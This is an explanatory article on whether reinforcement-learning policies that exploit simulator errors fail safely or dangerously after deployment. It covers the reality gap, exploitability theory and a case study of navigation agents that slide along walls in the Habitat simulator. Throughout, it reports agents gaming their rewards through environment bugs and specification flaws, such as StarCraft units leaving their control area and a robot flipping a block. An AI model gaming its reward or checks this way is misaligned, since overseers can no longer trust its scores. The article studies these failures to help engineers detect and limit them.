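# Whether policies that exploit simulator errors fail safely or dangerously after deployment

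## What a simulator exploit is and how it can end

A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only because a training environment differs from the world, or the rules, it stands for. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, a single attempt at the task from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy's parameters,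 usually the weights of a neural network, to raise the average return.

Training a policy takes a very large number of attempts, and real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Engineers therefore train in a simulator, where thousands of robots can run at once, as the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes. But a simulator is a model, and it is wrong in places. The differences between a simulator and the real system it imitates are called the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the gap to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, badly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous time into steps. For example, few simulators model the battery, and a real battery's voltage drops under load, so the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones.

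### Why training treats an error as part of the task

In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, training looks for policy parameters θ that maximise the expected return

J(θ, ξ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and ξ stands for the physical parameters of the environment: masses, friction, delays and so on. In a simulator, ξ takes the simulator's values. The real values appear nowhere in the calculation. If simulated boxes can pass through a simulated wall, then for the purposes of training a wall is something that boxes pass through, and a policy that makes use of this gets a higher J than one that does not. There is no second signal that marks some of the physics as a mistake.

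Policies also exploit errors in the software around the physics. The researcher Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments on a combat benchmark built on the game StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, so the team thought training was going to plan. When they watched the agents, they saw them running out of the area in which the learned policies had control. The game then handed the units to its own built-in AI, which fought well enough to collect the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They treat the bug as a symptom of a "failure of abstraction", an assumption about the world that the designer never thought to check.

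The standard countermeasure is domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many simulators with varied physical parameters so that it cannot rely on one setting. The objective becomes the average of J(θ, ξ) over a distribution of ξ, so a trick that works at only one value of friction adds little to that average. Averaging does not discourage the policy from exploiting errors that all the simulators share, such as a flaw in a common contact solver.

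### An exploit, a bad reward and a plain mismatch

Three different problems can leave a policy with a high score in training and poor behaviour afterwards, and people often confuse them. For example, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon, whose result is policies that "fail catastrophically when deployed in the real world". Telling the problems apart makes it easier to judge whether such policies do fail this way.

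A badly written reward can still be exploited on real hardware, whereas a simulator exploit stops earning reward once the simulator's error is gone. Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego-stacking task whose designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The simulated physics was correct, and a real arm could flip a real block and get the same reward. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the name "objective gap" for a related flaw, where the simulator's success test passes a part pushed in to the correct depth, although the same fit would come loose in a real fixture. Fixing either flaw requires rewriting the definition of success, because better physics would not help.

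The border is blurry in practice. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases largely by the repair: if the researchers changed the reward, it was a reward problem, and if they changed the environment, it was an environment problem. By that rule the StarCraft case counts as an environment exploit because the team altered the boundary logic. Had they fined the agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have gone in the other pile. (Hide-and-seek agents that ran off the edge of their world met both a wall and a penalty.)

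An ordinary mismatch, in which the policy adapts to the simulator's wrong values but gains nothing from their being wrong, is probably much more common than an exploit. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a policy trained in a standard environment was run in copies with altered gravity, torso length or thigh length, its return fell by an amount closely related to the size of the change. Mismatch can also end in a crash. In the hardware tests of *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), a quadrotor policy that cleared its obstacles in simulation hit one in reality. When the researchers put the simulated drone in the state just before the collision and ran the same policy again, it got past the obstacle, so the difference between simulator and world did matter. But this policy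 had learned by copying an expert controller, not by maximizing a reward, so it is hard to call its crash an exploit.

Some cases fall between exploit and mismatch. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy may learn motor commands too weak to move the real robot. If the reward penalises effort, the policy gains a little reward from the error; otherwise, this is only mismatch. It is not possible to tell from a real-world failure alone which of the two caused it, and evidence about exploits has to be interpreted with that in mind.

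### What an observer would record

The error disappears when the policy moves to a real machine or when someone repairs the environment. There are then four outcomes to look for, each defined without guessing what happened inside the network.

| Outcome | What the observer records |
|---|---|
| Partial loss of performance | The policy still does the task, with a lower return, success rate or accuracy; nothing breaks |
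| Harmless stop | The policy gets stuck, stands still or runs out of time; nothing breaks |
| Harmful failure | Damage to the machine, its surroundings, people or other systems |
| New exploit | The return is high again, the task remains undone, and the behaviour relies on a different flaw |

A new exploit may do damage, in which case the last two rows both apply. The first three rows roughly follow the order used by Muratore and colleagues, who describe a drop in performance as the best case, then a robot that does not move, and warn of danger to "the human and the robot" only when parameter errors make the system unstable.

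Whether these outcomes can be told apart depends on what is measured. The quadrotor study logged each flight as a success at the four-metre mark, a crash, or a timeout, which is enough to separate a stop from a collision. A single score is usually not enough. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested walking policies with a score that compares the robot's speed and turning rate with the commanded ones at each step, and gives zero for every step after a fall. A good policy scored 0.942 and standing still scored 0.069. But a robot that tracked its commands perfectly for 1.4 of an episode's 20 seconds and then fell over would also score about 0.07. Singh also reports the fall rate, which is needed to tell this robot from one that stands still. A new exploit is the hardest to catch because the return looks good, and the StarCraft team had to watch the agents play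 to find theirs.

Safety engineers have older terms for much of this. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) classifies a system with a fault by whether it stays safe and whether it still does its job. A fail-degraded system does both, at reduced performance. A fail-safe system gives up the job and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. A fail-unsafe system cannot stay safe. These categories correspond to the first three rows of the table, except that the fail-safe condition is there by design. A policy that jams against a table leg has stopped harmlessly by chance, and might have done something else on a staircase. The taxonomy also follows a road-vehicle standard that counts only injury to people as harm, whereas here a wrecked robot also counts.

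### Why "safe" depends on the machine

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a robot, this means a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. The obvious safe state for a wheeled robot is standing still with the power off. Even then, safety depends on the surroundings, since other drivers must still steer around a car that has pulled over after a fault.

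*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) points out that machinery standards assume a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking biped falls when its power is cut. The paper calls this the "fail-passive gap". The safe state of a humanoid is a balanced standstill, and the robot's own control policy has to keep it there. If that policy learned to rely on a simulator error, then the emergency stop depends on the faulty policy.

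A humanoid robot cannot stop safely from every state. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) measure whether a robot would survive a stop by the probability that a fixed fallback controller, starting from the robot's current state, reaches a stable stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. They call a state stoppable if that probability is high enough. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), forcing a robot to stay upright during a fast run or when both feet are off the ground can be worse than a controlled fall. The stop policy in that work succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 unfamiliar starting states. This is encouraging, but the tests were run in a simulator, so they have a reality gap too.

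*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses a 7 kg delivery drone that flies at about 120 metres. If it falls from that height, it hits the ground at around 48.5 metres per second with 8.2 kilojoules of energy. If the drone can still navigate after a failure, the plan is for it to hover or return to base. As a last resort, it stops its engines and deploys a parachute. Even then, landing on a busy road could kill several people, while hitting a parked car is rated as minor, so the severity of the same software fault can depend on what is below the drone.

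### Frozen, retrained and searching agents

What happens after deployment also depends on whether the policy is still learning. A frozen policy's parameters no longer change once it is in use. Roboticists use the term zero-shot deployment for running a simulator-trained policy this way instead of training it further on the real machine. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024), for example, describes flying such policies on the Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. A frozen policy whose exploit no longer works may repeat its old behaviour or do something odd, but it does not learn to exploit a new flaw, because nothing reinforces accidental successes.

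A policy that trains again after the change is under the same pressure as before in a new environment, so it may learn the task properly or find another error. Continued learning can cause damage, but it can also repair damage that is reversible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a toy agent that earned reward for chopping trees in a grid and never stopped learning. As the agent became competent, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before eventually learning to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

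An agent can also search within a single episode by trying a method, seeing the result, and trying another. A language model that writes and runs code can do this. It can search for new exploits even if its parameters are fixed, so in this respect it is like an agent that is still learning. Below, "frozen policy" means one that neither updates its parameters nor searches within an episode. Most of the robot evidence concerns frozen policies, while most of the evidence for new exploits comes from agents that retrain or search. Results for frozen policies do not carry over to agents that retrain or search, or vice versa.

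### Losing an ability or misdirecting it

The last distinction, between losing an ability and misdirecting it, comes from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a platform game, CoinRun, with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved for testing, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The study counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as lost ability, and separately counted runs in which it reached the end without the coin as misdirected ability. The agents' parameters stayed frozen throughout the tests, so misdirection needs no further learning.

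Langosco and colleagues suspect misdirected ability is the more dangerous of the two, because a capable agent can reach much worse states than an incapable one. In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck, and an agent that does nothing in this game usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When they instead swapped the expert for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and ran up a large negative score. It could observe the penalties as they came in, but it kept following when the sensible response was to stop and explore.

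This is hard to apply directly to simulator exploits, because in both studies the training reward was correct and the environment was sound. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works, which is what a simulator error gets wrong, so a policy that loses its exploit may look merely incompetent. But a robot that learned to slide along simulated walls can still drive well, and it may drive at a real wall. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment should reduce incompetence but can make things worse for an agent that plans towards the wrong goal.

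Incompetence is harmless only on some machines. Langosco and colleagues describe the risk from lost ability as limited to accidents, but a 7 kg drone or a walking humanoid has an accident when it loses the ability to stay up. The evidence therefore needs to show whether the policy loses its ability when the error disappears or keeps it and uses it on the wrong thing, and whether either outcome is safe on the machine it runs on.

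## Why training finds simulator errors, and what the theory says about the damage

Training selects policies by their simulated return, so an error that inflates the return of some policies makes training more likely to choose them. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the effect on a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the robot's gait, and each gait was scored by how far the robot travelled in 10 seconds. They searched for a good gait in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the better ones, and then ran the winner on the robot. Over ten repetitions, the winning gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real floor. The standard deviation rose from 55 to 425 millimetres, which suggests some winners walked fairly well and others went almost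 nowhere.

Since a gait had only two parameters, the researchers could map every possible gait, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. The two maps agreed on only a small zone of good gaits. In one corner, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly in reality. The best gaits covered about 1,500 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, so the robot could walk as far as it did in simulation, but the search had picked the wrong gait.

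### Koos's hypothesis

*Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers* (2010) hypothesizes that the best solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated phenomena, such as the most dynamic movements. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, describe this as a conflict between how efficient a solution is in simulation and how well it transfers. In legged robots, for example, the conflict arises because contact models simulate slipping poorly, and a gait that keeps the robot off balance amplifies small inaccuracies. In many simulators, a robot also bounces unrealistically high when it hits the ground, and a gait could use the bounce to gain distance.

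If the hypothesis holds in general, simulator errors would tend to favour fast, unstable movement, the kind that makes a heavy robot fall hard. The quadruped experiment cannot confirm this because the researchers scored only distance.

They did test a remedy that follows from the hypothesis. Their algorithm looked for gaits that travelled far in simulation and that it predicted the real robot would reproduce closely. It learned to make that prediction from about ten trials on the robot. The resulting gaits covered nearly the same distance in simulation and on the real robot, where they went further than gaits from any other method in the comparison. They still fell short of the 1,500-millimetre optimum. Some of the best real gaits are also highly tuned, so avoiding what the simulator models badly can rule them out.

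According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, Nick Jakobi argued more optimistically in 1997 that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" simulations are, provided that the controllers are reliably fit in them. His method added enough noise to the badly modelled phenomena that no controller could benefit from them. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general way to choose what to make noisy, or how. Both views accept that an optimiser will use whatever errors it can reach, but Jakobi's method requires the designer to know where the errors are.

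### Choosing the best of many scores

Even a simulator that is right on average about every policy will overrate the one that training chooses. Suppose a team has N policies that are all equally good in reality, with true return J. The simulator gives each a score of J plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The team deploys the policy with the highest score, which exceeds J by the largest of N errors. The expected size of that largest error depends on N:

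| Number of policies compared | Expected overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

The team is disappointed but has lost nothing, because every other policy was equally good. The team does lose when the simulator's errors are larger for some kinds of policy than for others, as in Koos's hypothesis. Say a cautious gait walks at 1.0 metre per second and the simulator models it exactly. Risky gaits walk at 0.8 metres per second in reality, but their simulated speeds have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the team tries ten risky gaits, at least one of them outscores the cautious gait about one time in five. If it tries 1,000, one of them practically always does. The team then deploys a gait that is 0.2 metres per second slower than the one it rejected, and about 0.32 slower than its own simulated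 score, so searching longer in the same simulator has made the result worse.

Unlike in this example, similar policies in real training have similar errors, so a million training steps are not equivalent to a million independent candidates. But training also moves step by step towards higher scores, including those that are high by mistake, rather than sampling policies at random.

### The simulation optimisation bias

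Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of overestimate for domain randomisation. They call it the simulation optimisation bias: the expected amount by which the best score found in simulation overstates the best score truly attainable. With θ and ξ as before, the true score of a policy is its average over the whole distribution of simulators, or domains:

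J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ].

Nobody can train on infinitely many domains, so training draws n of them and uses the sample average:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ).

For a policy fixed in advance, the sample average is right on average, because lucky draws of easy domains balance unlucky draws of hard ones. In symbols, E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). But training looks at the n domains first and then picks the policy that does best on them. Whatever the draw, the maximum is at least as large as the score of any particular policy θ:

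max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ).

Averaging both sides over all possible draws turns the right-hand side into J(θ). The inequality holds for every θ, so it also holds for the policy with the highest true score:

E[ max Ĵₙ ] ≥ max J.

This holds because the average of a convex function, such as a maximum, is at least as large as the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The left side minus the right side is the simulation optimisation bias, b. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the same policy is best in practically every draw.

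Adding domains reduces the bias or leaves it unchanged. A policy's average score over n + 1 domains equals the mean of its n + 1 averages that each leave out one domain. We could choose a different policy to maximize each of these smaller averages, but we must use one policy for the full average. The best score on n + 1 domains is therefore, on average, no higher than the best score on n.

The bias measures how far the simulated score is too high. How much worse the deployed policy is than the best available one is a separate quantity, the optimality gap:

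G(θ) = max J − J(θ).

The expected disappointment (simulated score minus true score) is the bias plus the expected gap. In the example with N equally good policies, the gap was zero, so all of the disappointment came from bias.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person does not know which planet it is, can change only how far the spring extends, and wants to fly as low as possible. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.9 metres of height.

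The derivation assumes that the world the robot will work in comes from the same distribution as the training domains. This restriction is serious because a bug shared by all the domains raises both Ĵₙ and J, so a policy can depend entirely on the bug while the bias is zero. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the assumption for a real robot.

### A stopping rule, tested on two balancing machines

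The researchers turned the optimality gap into a rule for when to stop training, which they named SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment). SPOTA trains a candidate policy on one random set of domains. It then trains several reference policies, each on a fresh set and each starting from the candidate. On every reference policy's own domains, it runs the reference and the candidate from the same starting states with the same noise, and records how much more return the reference earns. A large difference means that the candidate had overfitted to its own domains. (Where the reference does worse, SPOTA substitutes a better reference or counts the difference as zero.)

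SPOTA resamples the recorded differences many times to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average gap. If the limit is below a chosen threshold β, training stops. Otherwise the procedure starts again with more domains. The finished policy's average return should then be within β of the best attainable, with roughly the chosen level of confidence. SPOTA takes a lot of computation because every round trains all the reference policies as well as the candidate.

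Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two laboratory machines. A ball balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre, and a cart-pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 four-second runs on the ball balancer and 10 eight-second runs on the cart-pole, with no further training. Policies trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two ball-balancer trials and in every cart-pole trial. Policies trained in randomised simulators, with either SPOTA or an earlier method, EPOpt, succeeded in most cases.

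This study is good evidence that randomisation helps, but weaker evidence about exploits. For the ball balancer, the researchers suspect a wrong value for viscous friction. For the cart-pole, where every policy did worse than in simulation, they blame effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear. An ordinary mismatch between simulator and hardware would explain both results, even if no policy had exploited an error. The study also reports returns, and a low return could mean either that the ball came to rest off-centre or that it rolled away.

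### When a model ranks policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by the order of policies, without reference to an average over domains. Take two transition models, T and T′, one for the simulator and one for reality. Each gives the probability of every next state after every action. They are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

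J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

A designer who chooses between these two policies in the simulator will choose the wrong one.

The main theorem is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, meaning those that contain an open subset (some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities). On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and the same rewards and starting states in both models.

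The proof treats each model's return as a function of the policy. If the gradients of the two functions point in different directions at some policy, then some small step raises return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the models rank the policies at the two ends of that step in opposite orders. This can be ruled out only if the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset, and the proof shows that the models must then rank all policies alike. The theorem also applies to near-optimal policies, so considering only those does not help. For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no general condition that guarantees safety.

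The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, because the two policies may be almost identical, with a negligible difference in returns, and the theorem doesn't imply that training would produce either of them.

The paper's definition of model exploitation adapts the definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, replacing the wrong reward with a wrong transition model. Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the reverse is false. For example, if the reward depends only on which of two buttons an agent presses, rewarding the wrong button will mislead the agent, but wrong physics will make no difference.

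### The combination lock

A simulator can reverse the ranking of policies even when no policy profits from its errors. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, give an example modelled on a combination lock. At each of H steps, an agent chooses between two actions. It reaches a particular state just before the end only if it has chosen action 1 every time, like someone entering each digit correctly. The simulator is accurate up to that point but wrong about where that state leads. In reality, the best policy chooses action 1 throughout, but in the simulator the best policy chooses action 2 and doesn't try to open the lock.

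An agent that follows the simulator's best policy never reaches the state where the simulator is wrong, so it never collects the evidence needed to correct the error. Random experimentation barely helps, because the chance of making 19 correct choices in a row by coin toss is 1 in 524,288. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real episodes this approach needs grows exponentially with the episode length, H. An agent needs far fewer if it uses the simulator to learn how to reach every state and then explores reality that way.

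In this case, the policy behaves after deployment as it did in simulation and earns less than it could have. The policy gained nothing from the simulator's error, so this is not a simulator exploit. It still meets the 2026 definition of an exploitable model, so theorems about exploitable models cover missed opportunities as well as exploits that stop working.

Wagenmaker and colleagues found something similar on a real Franka robot arm, which had to push a 75-millimetre puck to the edge of a surface. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even though training had randomised the table's friction. When the policy kept learning on the arm, it settled on a poor solution in all six runs and never completed the task. All six runs succeeded when 15 deliberately varied exploration policies supplied the data for learning. A policy that keeps learning after deployment can therefore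 stay stuck, without correcting its mistake or finding a new exploit.

### How much return a wrong model can cost

An older result, the simulation lemma, limits how much expected return is lost to simulator errors. Let δ be the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of reaching any set of next states, over all states, actions and steps. Suppose an episode lasts H steps, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and rewards are the same in the simulator and in reality. Then the best policy in the simulator has an expected return in reality at most 2H²δ below that of the best real policy.

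At each step, the simulator and reality diverge with probability at most δ, and a divergence changes the return by at most H, the maximum return for a whole episode. Over H steps, any one policy's simulated and real returns therefore differ by at most H²δ. The policy that performs best in reality loses at most H²δ of its return in the simulator. The policy that performs best in the simulator has at least as high a simulated return, and it loses at most another H²δ in reality. Its real return is therefore at most 2H²δ below that of the best real policy.

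The limit loosens quickly. Over 100 steps, the lemma allows a loss of up to 20 out of a possible 100 when δ is 0.001. When δ is 0.005, it allows the full 100, so it no longer limits the loss.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a sharper version of the lemma to calculate a safe horizon. The paper first relaxes its definition: two models are ε-exploitable only if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. This ignores trivial reversals. It measures how far ahead a policy looks by the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for a discount γ of 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

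H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

With a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times longer. The paper's simpler rule, √(ε/δ), is slightly stricter.

Both results depend on δ, the *worst* error anywhere in the simulator. If a robot can drive through one table leg in the simulator but not in reality, the two disagree completely at that spot and δ is 1. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 then shrinks to two steps, and the simulation lemma gives no useful limit, however good the rest of the simulator is. The theory is therefore informative about small errors spread across a simulator, but it allows almost any loss from a definite bug of the kind that training tends to exploit.

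A two-state example proves that the safe horizon cannot be improved without further assumptions. The agent earns 1 at every step in the working state and nothing in the dead state, which it can never leave. In one model, action A is safe and action B moves the agent to the dead state with probability δ. In the other model, the two actions are swapped, so the best policy in one model is the worst in the other.

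### Equal losses, unequal harm

The lost return would be the same whether the dead state is a robot parked against a table leg or a robot lying in pieces.

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot earns 1 if it arrives within a minute and 0 otherwise. Two policies learn in a simulator where the robot can drive through table legs, and both earn 1 by taking that short cut. On the real floor, policy A stops when its distance sensor registers the table and waits there until time runs out. Policy B drives on at full speed and knocks the table over. Both earn 0, and since a route around the table would have earned 1, both have lost 1. A policy that shoved the table aside and still arrived on time would have lost nothing.

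The simulation optimisation bias, the optimality gap and the safe horizon all depend only on return, so they cannot show whether a policy will stop harmlessly or crash. Muratore and colleagues warn that policies which exploit a simulator can damage the robot. That is a reasonable engineering concern, but it does not follow from their formula, because a large bias is equally compatible with either outcome.

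The theory can cover harm if the return includes a penalty for it. Suppose that striking an object subtracts 10 from the return. Policy A still loses 1, but policy B now loses 11. The theorems still apply after rescaling, but rewards now span 11 units instead of 1, so every limit on the loss becomes 11 times as large. The worse the harm, the more accurate the simulator has to be to keep the limit low enough to be useful.

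Harm can also be counted separately, as it is in training methods that set a limit on it. In their proof, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that the probability of being in any given set of states at a given step differs between simulator and reality by at most Hδ. If the set is all states in which the robot has already struck something, then with 100 steps and a δ of 0.001, the real chance of a strike is at most ten percentage points above the simulated chance, for any policy. This limits the chance of harm itself, although ten points is a lot for a machine that works near people. With the table-leg bug, δ is 1, so the bound no longer limits the chance of a strike.

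A collision penalty changes the policy only if the simulator detects collisions. If the simulated robot passes through the table leg without a detected contact, training never applies the penalty, and A and B still earn the same simulated return.

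## One exploit followed into reality: robots that slide along walls

Researchers have tested one simulator exploit both on a real robot and in a simulator with the error fixed. It comes from Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to find their way through 3D scans of real buildings. When a simulated robot in Habitat drives into a wall, it slides along it. According to *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), sliding came from game engines, where it gives players smoother control. A real robot would stop when it hit the wall.

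### How sliding pays

*Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes the exploit in a task where the agent knows the distance and direction to a goal but has never seen the building. At each step the agent turns by 30 degrees, drives forward 25 centimetres, or declares that it has arrived. The simulator, Habitat, stores which parts of the floor the agent can occupy. If a forward step would end outside them, Habitat searches a small circle around the step for the permitted point closest to where the agent was heading, and slides the agent there. An agent that drives at the corner of a small obstacle can therefore end up past the corner.

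The scoring then adds a second error. The usual score for this task is SPL, or success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the goal in episode i and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. Habitat measures pᵢ by adding up the straight-line distance from the start of each step to its end. If the agent slid around a corner during a step, that line goes through the wall, and the measured route is shorter than the one the agent travelled. No episode can score above 1, so an impossibly short route earns nothing extra. But an agent that goes a metre out of its way still gets a perfect score if sliding around corners takes a metre off its measured route.

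Sliding can earn an agent more reward even when the reward doesn't depend on path length. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025), the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for arriving, minus a small penalty for every step. An agent that slides along a wall can keep getting closer, without spending the steps it would need to turn away if the wall stopped it. In *Out of the Box* (Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues, 2021), the agent drove into obstacles instead of avoiding them, although its reward included a penalty for each collision. Presumably the reward for the progress it made by sliding exceeded the penalty.

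### A real room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues tested nine agents on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot, in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They placed cardboard boxes in three arrangements of increasing difficulty and scanned each arrangement to make a copy in Habitat. Every agent drove five routes three times in each arrangement, both on the robot and in the copy, which made 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. A run succeeded if the agent declared its arrival within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps. The robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact, and the researchers capped collisions at 40 per run to protect the robot.

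Each agent had trained for 500 million steps in scans of 72 other buildings, and its policy was frozen during the tests. Some agents saw a colour image, some a depth image, and some depth estimated from a colour image. The agents also differed in whether their training simulator allowed sliding and in how much random error it added to their movements.

The researchers wanted to know whether an agent that does better in simulation also does better on the robot. They measured this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation across agents:

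SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ],

where sᵢ is agent i's result in simulation, rᵢ is its result in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents. A value near 1 means that simulated results are a good guide to real ones, and a value near 0 means that they are of little use.

Under the settings of a 2019 navigation contest held in Habitat, which allowed sliding, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their success rates on the robot varied widely. The researchers then searched over simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of movement noise. The correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding off and no noise. The contest settings had no noise either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. For SPL, the correlation rose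 from 0.603 to 0.875, and of the 36 pairs of agents, the number that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

The value of 0.844 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents on which they report the result. The same kind of selection produces the simulation optimisation bias. Still, the improvement was large, and there was an obvious physical reason to expect one.

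The correlation of 0.18 is evidence that Habitat with sliding predicted real-world performance poorly, but it does not show what happened to the agents that had learned to slide, because a correlation does not measure how well agents perform. If every agent succeeded exactly half as often on the robot as in simulation, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that robots can also perform well on average while the correlation is low, in which case engineers cannot use the simulator to tell which changes will help.

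### Did the policies "fail disastrously"?

Kadian and colleagues' results do not support their claim that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", where the robot stops on contact. The following table gives each agent's average SPL in the three tests. The agents did not change between tests.

| What the agent saw | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Real robot |
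|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Yes | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Depth | No | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | No | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | No | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Colour | No | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

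On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding had SPL scores between 0.58 and 0.64. A failed run counts as 0 and a successful one as at most 1, so SPL cannot exceed the success rate, and each of these agents must have reached its goal in at least about 58% of its 45 real runs. They averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six agents trained without sliding. Among the colour-camera agents, the one trained with sliding scored well above the two trained without it. With each of the other two kinds of vision, the agent trained with sliding came second of three.

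This does not mean that training with sliding is harmless, because no two agents in the experiment differ only in sliding. The agents trained with sliding had no movement noise in training, and all the others had some. Noise seems to affect performance on the robot, because among the agents trained without sliding, the one with more noise did better for every kind of vision.

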